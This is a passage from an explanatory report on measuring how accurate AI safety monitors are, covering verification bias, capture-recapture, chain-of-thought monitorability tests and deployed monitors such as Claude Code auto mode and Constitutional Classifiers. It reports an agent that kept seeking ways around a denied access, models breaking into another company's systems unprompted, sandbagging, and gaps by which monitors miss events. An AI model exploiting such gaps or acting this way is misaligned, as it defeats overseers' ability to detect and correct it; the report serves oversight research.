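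Loconte and colleagues estimated how accuracy varied with the source of the labels, averaging over other differences between the studies:

| How researchers established the truth | Estimated accuracy | Difference from verified truth |
|---|---|---|
| Verified for each statement | 82.2% | – |
| From instructions to lie or be truthful, without checking compliance | 87.9% | +5.7 points |
| Inferred from a plausible proxy, such as a court decision | 77.0% | −5.2 points |
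| Inferred from a weak proxy, such as human impressions | 12.8% | −69.4 points |

The last figure, 12.8%, is not a believable measure of accuracy, since reversing every verdict would make the detector right 87.2% of the time. Nearly all the studies in that row used text collected from the internet, and Loconte and colleagues warn that their analysis can't fully separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the data. Even without that row, the estimates range over 11 points. The type of classifier made less difference, with estimates from 78.7% for large language models to 83.4% for smaller models of a related design.

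The higher accuracy for instructed lies fits the results for AI models, where detectors did much better on instructed deception than on deception nobody had requested. Loconte and colleagues suggest that truth and lies may differ more clearly when people follow instructions than in ordinary life. Deception probes tested mainly on instructed lies could therefore seem more accurate than they would be in use.

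Wrong labels can make a detector look less or more accurate than it is. Suppose that a detector is right in 82% of cases and that 10% of the labels are wrong. If the detector's errors and the label errors are independent, the detector agrees with the labels in 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 75.6% of cases. But the people who supplied the labels may have been misled by the same cues as the detector. If every wrong label falls on a case that the detector also gets wrong, it agrees with the labels in 82% + 10% = 92% of cases.

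## How can errors be measured when nobody knows the truth?

Most sessions that a monitor examines in use never get a label. Reviewers read the flagged sessions and rarely open the others. They find false alarms as they work through the flags, but the misses are in unflagged sessions, which nobody has a reason to read.

This makes some error rates much easier to measure than others. In the running example, a team that reviews all 10,089 flags finds the 90 real events, so it knows the precision. It also knows the false alarm rate almost exactly, because there were 9,999 false flags and nearly all of the million sessions must be free of the event. Even if the monitor had missed 1,000 events, the rate would round to 1.0%. But the hit rate is 90 divided by the total number of events, which the team doesn't know. The hit rate is 90% if the monitor missed 10 events, but only 10% if it missed 810.

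### Checking only what the monitor flags

If the team calculated the hit rate from the sessions it has checked, the result would come out at 100% however many events the monitor had missed, because all 90 known events are in flagged sessions. Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. It arises when doctors give the definitive test, such as a biopsy, mainly to patients whose first test was positive.

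Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 500 patients have a scan for cancer:

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancers found | Estimated cancers among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But doctors biopsied three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal scans, so they found few of the cancers that the scan had missed. To correct for this in the last column, we assume that, in each row, the patients who weren't biopsied had cancer as often as those who were. On that assumption, the scan caught 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%, and the false alarm rate falls from 42% among biopsied patients to 9% among all patients.

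The correction is wrong if doctors had some other reason for choosing whom to biopsy, such as symptoms. If reviewers open unflagged sessions mainly because customers have complained about them, those sessions will probably contain more events than other unflagged sessions. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes another problem, differential verification, in which patients get different definitive tests, which can disagree. A company would have this problem if investigators checked flagged sessions against the server's records but only skimmed the transcripts of unflagged ones.

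The correction is also very sensitive to chance when few misses are known. If the 40 biopsies of patients with normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected hit rate would have been 77%. With one it would have been 87%, and with none, 100%. Cronin and Vickers point to a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected hit rate of 100%. A single missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

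### How many silences would someone have to read?

To look for misses without this bias, reviewers can read a random sample of unflagged sessions. If none of the n sessions they read contains the event, we can be 95% confident that its true share is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and it is the same calculation we used earlier to set thresholds from harmless sessions. For example, if reviewers read 10,000 unflagged sessions and find no event, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 unflagged sessions are misses.

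But there are 989,911 silences, so this still allows up to 297 misses, nearly three times the total number of events in the example. With 90 events caught, the hit rate could be anywhere from 23% to 100%. The example actually has only 10 misses, and an audit of this size has about a 90% chance of finding none of them.

To show that the hit rate is at least 80%, the team would have to rule out 23 or more misses, which would require reading about 120,000 unflagged sessions without finding an event in any of them. The attempt would probably fail, because a sample that large has about a 73% chance of including at least one of the 10 real misses.

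These figures assume that readers always recognise the event. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues drop this assumption in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026). They built AI scanners that search transcripts of AI agents taking tests for flaws in the tests, such as broken tools or answers that the agent could look up. They calculate that, to rule out a flaw rate of 5%, people who notice 80% of flaws must read about 75 transcripts and find none. A scanner that detects 50% must search about 120. The rule of three gives the same numbers if we also divide by the share of flaws noticed: 3 / (0.05 × 0.8) = 75 and 3 / (0.05 × 0.5) = 120. If readers notice 80% of events, the upper limit on misses in the audit of 10,000 silences rises from 297 to 371.

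The same problem applies to human readers, because someone still has to find out what share of events they notice. In the final test by Mohl and colleagues, the human reviewers could see the scanners' output before they gave their own verdicts. This helped them find some flaws that would have been difficult or impossible to find unaided, but it also meant that their labels were not independent of the scanners. If reviewers tended to accept a scanner's verdict, the scanner would have looked more accurate than it was.

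### Reading the most suspicious silences first

If the monitor gives each session a score, reviewers can find more misses with the same effort by reading more of the sessions just below the threshold. Suppose that 8 of the 10 misses are among the 10,000 unflagged sessions with the highest scores. If reviewers read half of these and one in 200 of the other 979,911 unflagged sessions, they read about 9,900 sessions and can expect to find about four misses.

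To estimate the total, the auditors give more weight to misses they were less likely to read. A miss from the high-scoring group counts as 2, because they read only half of that group, and a miss from the low-scoring group counts as 200, because they read only one in 200. This gives the right total on average, but any single estimate may be far from it. About 99 audits in 100 will find neither of the two misses in the low-scoring group and estimate around 8, while the other will estimate at least 200.

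Cronin and Vickers simulated this kind of sampling with 5,000 patients. Doctors checked 10% of them, mostly those with high test scores, and the analysis corrected for the uneven checking. The test's true AUROC was 0.750. Across 2,000 simulations, the corrected estimates averaged 0.758, but the middle 95% ranged from 0.577 to 0.860. A study that gave everyone the definitive test would need only about 100 patients to be as precise.

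Weighted sampling also leaves more uncertainty about the sessions that reviewers mostly skip. If they read 4,900 low-scoring sessions and find no event, that group could still contain up to about 600 misses by the rule of three, twice as many as after the random audit. Those misses could be the most serious ones, since a model that had learned to avoid the monitor would produce low-scoring sessions.

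### Comparing the monitor with a second source

People sometimes learn about events without the monitor's help. Suppose staff report 12 sessions in which they noticed the event, and the monitor had flagged all 12. If the true hit rate were h, the chance of this would be h¹², which is 5% when h is about 78%. The hit rate could therefore still be as low as 78%, which would mean about 25 misses if the monitor caught 90 events.

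*Capture-recapture* uses a second source to estimate the total number of events. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch and mark n₁ animals, release them, later catch n₂ animals, and count how many of these, m, already have a mark. The marked share of the second catch should be close to the marked share of the whole population, so

m / n₂ ≈ n₁ / N, and therefore N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

If the monitor had flagged only 10 of the 12 reported sessions, the estimate would be 90 × 12 / 10 = 108 events, of which the monitor missed 18. Chapman's version of the formula, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1, is better for small numbers and gives 106.5.

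False entries in either list inflate the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) tests the method on links within a computer-checked mathematical text and shows that if one list is complete and correct, the estimate equals the true number divided by the other list's precision. If the team had a complete list of the 100 events but compared it with all 10,089 flags instead of the 90 confirmed ones, it would estimate 100 × 10,089 / 90 = 11,210 events.

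A more basic assumption is that the monitor is as likely to catch the events that staff notice as the ones they don't. Suppose 60 of the 100 events are blatant, 40 are subtle, and staff notice only blatant ones. A monitor that caught every blatant event and no subtle ones would have flagged all 12 reported sessions, but its hit rate would be 60%. If staff noticed the events only because they had seen the monitor's alerts, the reports would provide no evidence about misses.

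*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used capture-recapture to estimate how many of AI agents' actions were missing from every log. In the main experiment, Theodoro repeatedly shut down and restarted the software that passed log records along. The evidence came from the sending side's records, the receiving side's access logs, and the final state of the system. The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had set aside another 23 runs because of problems with the data. Counting those as failures gives 269 of 300, which doesn't meet the standard set in advance.

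Without the final state, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, probably because both sets of logs lost records during the same shutdowns, so an action missing from one was often missing from the other. Smaller violations of the assumptions also made the interval unreliable. In one simulation, where the logs were 20% more likely to lose actions that left no trace in the final state, the interval was barely wider than before but contained the true number only 18.7% of the time. Nothing in the output revealed the problem, so Theodoro recommends checking the assumptions by examining how the logs work. The same advice applies to a monitor and staff reports.

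### Tests with the answers built in

Instead of searching for events, developers can set up situations in which they already know what happened. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 such tests. In each one, a monitor has to work out something about a model's behaviour from its chain of thought, its actions or both. The tests follow three designs:

- *Intervention tests* change the model's situation, for example by adding a hint to a question. The monitor has to detect that the change influenced the answer.
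- *Process tests* use problems with only a few possible solutions, which experts list in advance. A model that gets the right answer must have used one of them, and the monitor has to identify the steps.
- *Outcome-property tests* use tasks where researchers can measure the event from the output, such as whether a program cheats. The monitor has to predict the result.

The score is the hit rate multiplied by the *true negative rate*, which is the share of cases without the event that the monitor leaves unflagged. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses the same score under the name g-mean². The monitor in the running example would score 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891. A monitor that flags either everything or nothing scores zero.

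The score doesn't depend on the base rate, so it is useful for comparing tests but shows little about how far to trust a flag. A monitor with a hit rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 10% would also score 0.891. In the running example, about one in 1,000 of its flags would be right, compared with one in 112 for our monitor.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only the model's actions and final output. More time to think also helped monitors more when they could read the chain of thought. Asking the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint, improved monitoring when the monitor could read the model's reasoning about the question, but less so when it saw only the answer.

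OpenAI's models were generally easy to monitor, and usually easier when they reasoned for longer. But scores were very low on Scruples, which tests whether monitors can detect that a model is trying to please the user. Overall monitorability did not fall much over two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs.

### Which answers did the hint cause?

An intervention test can show that a hint affects a model's answers without showing which answers it caused. Suppose a model gives answer B in 20 of 100 runs without a hint, and in 80 of 100 runs with a hint that points to B. The hint clearly had a large effect, but in any one of those 80 runs the model might have answered B anyway. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) defines an answer as caused by the hint if it occurs with the hint but would not have occurred without it. We can't observe the same run both with and without the hint, so we can't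 tell which of the 80 answers meet this definition.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, which accompanied OpenAI's release of most of the tests in April 2026, explain how they use the *total effect* (TE) instead:

TE = P(B | hint) − P(B | no hint) = 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60

Without the hint, the model would have answered B in about 20 of the runs, so the hint must have caused at least 60 of the 80 B answers, a share of TE / P(B | hint) = 75%. The monitor gets full marks for its hit rate if it attributes at least 75% of the B answers to the hint, and proportionally lower marks if it attributes fewer. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* also uses this scoring rule.

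This measures how many answers the monitor attributes to the hint, but not whether they are the right ones. Suppose the hint caused 60 of the answers, and the monitor flags 40 of those plus all 20 of the answers that the model would have given anyway. The monitor would get a perfect score because it flagged 60 answers, even though it caught only 67% of the answers the hint caused. False alarms are easier to count, because a monitor must be wrong if it flags a run as influenced by a hint when the run had none.

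### A fall in monitorability that was noise

The estimated total effect is unreliable when the hint makes little difference. OpenAI's researchers run each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without. Suppose the hint has no effect, but by chance the model gives the hinted answer 3 times without it and 6 times with it. The estimated total effect is then 0.10, so the test treats at least half of the 6 answers as caused by the hint. A monitor that correctly attributes none of them to the hint scores zero.

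In the original research, OpenAI discarded questions where the hint's estimated effect was zero or negative. This did not remove all the questions where the hint had no effect, because chance alone makes the estimate positive for nearly half of them.

One test concerns *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it could. Late in a large training run, monitorability on this test appeared to fall, as if the model had learned to hide its sandbagging. Guan and colleagues later found that the fall was noise. By that stage the prompts had little effect, and many of the model's wrong answers were ordinary mistakes that often didn't match the wrong answer suggested by the hint.

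Keeping only the questions with large estimated effects would create a new bias if the same runs were used to calculate the score, because some of those estimates are large by luck. Guan and colleagues therefore divide each question's runs at random. They use 60% to decide whether the question qualifies, which requires an estimated effect more than 1.96 times its standard error. They calculate the score from the other 40%, which the luck in the first group can't affect.

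With this method, fewer than 10% of the sandbagging questions qualified from about step 600 of the training run onwards, and OpenAI does not report results below that threshold. The correction therefore removes the evidence that monitorability fell, but we don't know whether it stayed the same.

### Discarded questions and possible "impossible" tasks

The new method discards most of the data when hints have weak effects. In 2026, researchers outside OpenAI ran the hint test on three sizes of an open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. They repeated the selection 100 times, drawing a new random sample from the runs each time. The ranges below cover the three models:

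| Question set | Questions | Average share that qualified | Questions that qualified every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 90 | 19–24% | 7–15 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 445 | 16–17% | 24–31 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 500 | 3–5% | 2–6 |

OpenAI's 10% rule would exclude all the MATH results. Even where enough questions qualify, the qualifying questions differ between models, so a difference between two models' scores may reflect a difference in the questions.

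Outcome-property tests need correct labels, though they don't need a total effect. One of OpenAI's tests gives a model coding tasks with limits meant to be impossible to meet, so that any program that passes must have cheated. OpenAI sets each limit by dividing the length or running time of a reference solution by some factor. In one task, the reference solution had 1,317 characters and the limit was 96. The model DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a correct solution with 93.

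The outside researchers recreated these tasks, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed in 72 of 750 attempts. Some of the passes were honest solutions, including all 14 in the version with the strictest limits on running time. The test would label all 14 as cheating, so a monitor that correctly flagged none of them would have a measured hit rate of zero.

Very strict length limits cause a different difficulty, because whether breaking them is cheating depends partly on how cheating is defined, as in the disputes over what counts as deception. In one task, the limit was 20 characters but the reference solution had 456. The model reasoned that the limit must be a mistake, changed it to 2,000 and solved the task. In the tasks with length limits, the monitor's score rose by about 17 percentage points when the researchers counted only passes that broke the rules without a good reason.

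They also argue that intervention and process tests provide little evidence about a monitor's ability to catch misbehaviour. A model that openly mentions a harmless hint might still hide something worse. This criticism is fair, but a wrong label does the most direct damage in outcome-property tests, which they prefer.

### What disagreement alone can prove

Even without labels, we can prove that a monitor is faulty. If two monitors give opposite verdicts on the same session, at least one is wrong. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) turns this into a general test for groups of classifiers.

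Even when nobody knows the truth, a monitor's verdicts rule out some combinations of right and wrong answers. Suppose a monitor examines 10 sessions. There are 286 possible combinations of how many sessions should be flagged, how many of those it flags and how many of the others it correctly leaves unflagged. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) calculates that only 35 remain once we know that the monitor raised 4 flags. One of the 35 is a perfect score, so the number of flags can't prove that the monitor made a mistake. With two monitors, the verdicts may show that they can't both have done well.

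In one example, language models graded another model's answers to 281 arithmetic problems. The requirement was that each grader be right more than half the time on wrong answers and also more than half the time on correct ones. Mistral Large judged 27 answers to be wrong, while GPT-4 Turbo judged 234 to be wrong. We can prove that they did not both meet the requirement:

1. With 27 flags, Mistral Large can have caught more than half of the wrong answers only if there were at most 53 of them.
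2. If there were at most 53 wrong answers, at least 181 of GPT-4 Turbo's 234 flags were on correct answers.
3. GPT-4 Turbo would then have rejected at least 79% of the correct answers, which breaks the requirement.
4. So at least one of the two graders failed, however many answers were really wrong.

The true answers, which the proof doesn't use, show that both models failed. Mistral Large caught only 26 of 237 wrong answers, and GPT-4 Turbo accepted only 21 of 44 correct ones.

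This alarm is sound for the event "at least one of these classifiers falls short of the requirement". It goes off only if the event occurs in every situation that fits the observed verdicts, the same rule we used to build a sound monitor from Alglave and Cousot's groups of situations that look the same. The alarm is not complete, because classifiers that make the same mistakes don't disagree. If both graders had judged the same 27 answers to be wrong, there would have been no alarm. The alarm also doesn't identify which classifier falls short.

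An alarm based only on totals is of little use when events are rare. With the 50% requirement, two classifiers are certain to set it off if their numbers of flags differ by at least half the number of cases. Our monitor flags about 1% of sessions, so a broken second monitor that flagged nothing would not set it off. The totals don't rule out that there were no events, in which case both monitors would meet the requirement. Reviewers can settle this by confirming even one event, because the monitor that never flags then has a hit rate of zero.

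Comparing verdicts case by case can reveal more than comparing totals. In *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) considers two judges who have identical totals but disagree on every case. At most one can be right on each case, so they can't both be more than 50% accurate.

The alarm is sound only if the calculation is correct. In both of his 2025 papers, Corrada-Emmanuel considers two graders who labelled the same 25 pairs of chatbot answers, marking each pair as a win for the first answer, a win for the second or a tie. He wrongly concludes that the graders can't both be right more than half the time on every label. If the correct labels were 6 wins for the first answer, 14 for the second and 5 ties, both graders could have given their recorded verdicts and been right at least 60% of the time on every label. Both graders did in fact fall below 50% on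 at least one label, but their disagreements don't prove this.

We can estimate the error rates themselves if we also assume that three monitors make their errors independently. There are eight possible patterns of verdicts for a session, and since their frequencies add up to 100%, they give us seven separate measurements. There are also seven unknowns: the base rate, three hit rates and three false alarm rates. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues show that the equations have two solutions, which are the same except that events and non-events are swapped. If we know that events are rare, we can tell which solution is right.

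Sometimes the equations give an impossible result, such as a rate that isn't a real number, which shows that the errors were not independent. But they can also give a believable result that is wrong. Monitors built from similar models probably miss some of the same events. If all three always miss some kind of event, sessions containing it look the same in the data as sessions where nothing happened.

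## How have monitors in use performed, and what makes their reliability change?

Companies that run monitors on live traffic mostly publish counts of flags. Some of these counts put a limit on an error rate, but others are consistent with almost any rate.

### OpenAI's coding agents

OpenAI's staff use AI agents to write code, and a monitor reviews what the agents do. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports the company's figures for five months of use. The monitor uses OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 Thinking. Within 30 minutes of the end of a session, it reads the whole record, including the chain of thought, and assigns a category and severity level to anything suspicious, which people then investigate.

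| Published figure | Bears on | What we can infer |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 alerts of moderate severity in tens of millions of sessions | Soundness | The false alarm rate at this level is at most about 1 in 10,000 |
| The monitor flagged every case that staff reported | Completeness | It catches events of the kind that people notice |
| A perfect score on a test with sabotaged code | Completeness | It catches sabotage in a test that is easier than real use |
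| No alerts at the highest severity in real sessions | Neither | There were no such events, or the monitor missed them |
| Less than 0.1% of traffic outside the monitor's coverage | Neither | The monitor has given no verdict on these sessions |

The limit on the false-alarm rate holds even if all 1,000 alerts were wrong. It is a hundred times lower than the 1% in the running example, but precision could still be high or low. Many of the alerts came from tests in which staff provoked misbehaviour, and these can make a monitor look more precise than it is. Suppose that 600 alerts came from tests and were all correct, while only 40 of the 400 from ordinary work were correct. Overall precision would be 64%, but precision on ordinary work would be 10%.

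The monitor's agreement with staff reports is weak evidence of completeness, since even 12 matches out of 12 would be compatible with a hit rate of 78%. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how many events the monitor misses in real use.

The monitor has still been useful. It flagged incidents that no one had reported, and OpenAI used its findings to improve other safeguards. In one case, an agent that had been denied access kept looking for ways around the restriction. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this and changed them. Similar incidents then became rarer but did not stop.

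### Classifiers that block dangerous answers

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) trained the first generation on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. These classifiers raised Claude's refusal rate in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) ran a successor on a month of real traffic, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. This was a *shadow deployment*, which normally means that a system records its verdicts without acting on them.

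Anthropic describes the 0.05% in its summary of the work as the refusal rate "on harmless queries". The paper defines it as the refusal rate on all queries, which could include some real attacks. The difference hardly matters if attacks are rare, because the false alarm rate then can't be much higher than the share of all queries that the classifier flags.

The summary also describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. The drop was only about a third when Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, because their version of the earlier system refused 0.073% of production traffic. Two intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The final system's main advantage was that it used less than a seventh of the compute of the more efficient intermediate design.

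The new system has two stages. A probe sent 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. So fewer than one in 100 of the probe's flags led to a flag from the whole system.

To estimate the first generation's hit rate, Sharma and colleagues used attacks kept out of the training data. These attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers therefore stopped about 95% of the attacks that the model itself would not have refused. This figure applies to attacks like those in the test.

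People trying to find weaknesses in the newer system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. This result measures how hard it is to find a weakness, not the hit rate, because once someone has found one, the monitor may miss every session that uses it. The result also doesn't establish that the newer system is harder to defeat than the design before it, in which people found five serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, if the discoveries were independent, 198,000 attempts would reveal at most one serious weakness about half the time.

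Google DeepMind's published error rates come from test data, although the work informed the probes it uses with Gemini. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding requests and 6.7% of legitimate cybersecurity questions. It missed 8.6% of short requests for help with attacks. A flag on a short request therefore multiplies the odds that the request seeks help with an attack by about 130 if the alternative is ordinary coding, but only by about 14 if the alternative is a legitimate security question. A reviewer at a security company should give the same flag much less weight than a reviewer at a games company.

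### A monitor that approves an agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its users for permission before it ran most commands. In *auto mode*, a classifier makes the decision instead. A quick first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first stage flagged. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the error rates on three sets of actions:

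| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real dangerous actions | Misses on 1,000 artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but the share of real dangerous actions that get through rises from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% comes from only 52 examples, so the true share could be between about 9% and 30%. It may also be higher for dangerous actions in general, because the examples leave out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

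In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The classifier has to detect dangerous actions taken without permission, and the lack of permission is harder to detect than the danger.

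Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with human approval (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Each of 1,053 paid testers received one clearly dangerous request among ordinary ones. The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous requests, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers became less careful as sessions went on, refusing about 17% early but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. They were not working on their own projects, so developers with something to lose might do better.

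The study also shows that checking a monitor only against the problems staff report can overestimate its hit rate. Auto mode blocked 137 of the 143 commands that the testers had refused (96%), but only 800 of the 910 that they had approved (88%).

At Gusto, a software company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one blocked action. False alarms alone could produce that figure. With a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action and independent errors, 10% of harmless sessions would include a block if each session had about 26 actions. This makes the figure hard to interpret, though Anthropic cites it as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks".

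### Cases the monitor never sees

A published hit rate covers only what the monitor examines. Suppose the monitor in the running example catches 90 of 100 events in its million sessions, and another 1,000 uncovered sessions contain 20 events. Its hit rate is 90% on the sessions it examines, but the company detects only 90 of 120 events, or 75%. A 0.1% gap in coverage can lower detection this much if events are concentrated there. The uncovered traffic from OpenAI's internal agents comes mainly from unusual or local set-ups, where agents may behave differently.

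For outside developers, OpenAI lists three levels of coverage:

- If a request uses the Responses interface and preserves the conversation in one of three specified ways, the monitor examines it and can stop the conversation.
- If it uses Responses without any of these, the monitor examines it and can send an alert, but can't stop the conversation automatically.
- If it uses Chat Completions, the monitor doesn't examine it.

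A developer could therefore lose automatic stopping by changing how an application stores its conversations, without changing anything that looks like a safety setting. The documentation also warns that alerts aren't a complete audit history, so an empty list of alerts doesn't show that the monitor examined every session and found nothing.

Other gaps are deliberate. Auto mode lets Claude read files and edit those inside the user's project without consulting the classifier, because reading changes nothing and users can review the edits. Anthropic also removes Claude's own messages and the results of its commands from the classifier's input, so that neither Claude's arguments nor text on a malicious web page can lead it to a bad decision. As a result, if Claude cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether Claude found that name in a list or made it up.

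A gap can also arise when a company has a good monitor but doesn't use it everywhere. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, without being told to. OpenAI later tested its safeguards on the incident and concluded that the ones it was using in production at the time would have prevented it. If so, the problem was that OpenAI had not applied them in this case.

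### Verdicts that arrive after the action

A late flag can be as accurate as an early one, but it can't prevent the event. OpenAI's monitor for outside developers works *asynchronously*, meaning the agent continues while the monitor examines what it has done. An action may be complete before the monitor flags it, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo the action. Even an alert marked "request paused" shows only that the system registered a block, not that the agent stopped.

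Auto mode gives its verdict before the action, so a correct flag can prevent the harm, but the action's results are not yet available as evidence. A monitor that runs at the end of the session can use them. For example, if an agent runs a script with a harmless-sounding name, a later record may show that the script deleted a database. Developers who move a monitor's verdict earlier should therefore measure its error rates again.

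The software around a monitor can also cause delays. During tests of the first Constitutional Classifiers, a fault let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues first thought that one participant had found a general way past the classifiers, but the flag was correct and the system had acted too late.

### A change in the base rate

Precision depends on the base rate, so it can change even when the monitor doesn't. If developers fix the instructions that caused most of the misbehaviour, and events in the running example become ten times rarer, precision falls from 0.9% to 0.09%. A team that tracked only precision would mistake this improvement in its agents for a decline in its monitor.

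The number of flags is no easier to interpret. With N sessions and a base rate of p, we should expect

flags = N × [p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false alarm rate]

A change in any of the three rates could reduce the number of flags. In the running example, nearly all the flags are false, so halving the number of events would reduce the total only from 10,089 to about 10,045. If the total fell by half, the main cause would have to be that the monitor was flagging harmless sessions less often.

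This matters when companies use flags to compare models. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may misbehave less, but some of the fall could come from a lower hit rate, because OpenAI states in the system card, the safety report published with the model, that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Reviewers could separate the two explanations by reading a random sample of unflagged sessions from each model.

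### Inputs unlike the test data

The hit rate and false alarm rate can also change with the inputs. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short requests and then tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, most of it computer code. These are the results for three of the probes:

| How the probe combines its scores | Misses, short requests | Misses, long prompts | False alarms, short requests | False alarms, long prompts |
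|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Uses the highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Uses the highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

The first probe fails because it averages over all tokens, so harmless text dilutes the harmful part. A 90-token request among 900,000 tokens of ordinary code contributes only 0.01% of the average. Using the highest-scoring tokens instead prevents this, but a long prompt has many more tokens that might score highly by accident. The third probe requires several neighbouring tokens to score highly, which makes such accidents rarer.

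Testing only on short prompts would have revealed little of this. All three probes have similar error rates on short prompts, and the one with an 82% false alarm rate on long prompts misses fewer cases on short ones than the probe that averages. Developers could train on long prompts instead, but Kramár and colleagues found this cost 22 times as much.

Smaller shifts in the data also matter, because two monitors with the same refusal rate on one dataset may have different rates on another. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%.

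Artificial examples can also be easier to catch than real ones. Auto mode missed 5.7% of the artificial data leaks but 17% of the real dangerous actions, although the two sets contained different kinds of action. Tests can instead overstate the miss rate when testers choose examples because they are hard. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, designed attacks on auto mode and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then improved the classifier. The miss rate across all the attacks, including some that Anthropic never saw, fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

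When a person or a model adapts its behaviour to a monitor, error rates measured on unadapted behaviour no longer apply.

### Training that makes silence less informative

Training can change the monitored model so that the same monitor detects less. In experiments by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, rewarding a model for satisfying a monitor could leave the monitor catching almost none of the cheating. OpenAI has committed to not training its most advanced reasoning models directly on the content of their chains of thought, but it has done such training by accident.

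During reinforcement learning, language models called graders help decide how much reward each attempt earns. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines a case in which OpenAI accidentally let some graders read the chain of thought, including the graders for 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which affected 8% of the training episodes for three of its models.

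OpenAI checked for damage by testing whether seeing the chain of thought had changed the graders' scores, and whether the models' monitorability scores had changed over the affected training. Neither check found a clear effect. Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, mostly agrees with OpenAI that serious damage is unlikely, but points out that both checks could have missed a small effect. If a model wrote about wanting power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the graders marked it down each time, that would be 15 attempts in every million overall. These training runs are so large that this might still be enough to teach the model not to mention such goals, without changing its other reasoning.

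The reviewer estimates a probability of about 3% that the training suppressed signs of bad goals in this way. Even if it did, the model's reasoning would probably still show an attempt to do damage. But it would no longer provide earlier evidence about the model's aims, and the absence of bad goals in the reasoning would no longer be reassuring.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026) also provided encouraging evidence that models could not easily hide their reasoning. Researchers gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks with an instruction about how to write the chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The models complied in between 0.1% and 15.4% of cases. Their reasoning often mentioned that they were breaking the instruction, but they continued to break it. Larger models had somewhat more control,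 but longer reasoning and further training reduced it. Telling models that someone was monitoring them increased their control only slightly.

This test provides only indirect evidence about monitoring. A model that can't write in lowercase on request may still be able to leave out an incriminating sentence, and the researchers acknowledge that their test covers a narrow range of skills. They proposed repeating it with each new model as an early warning.

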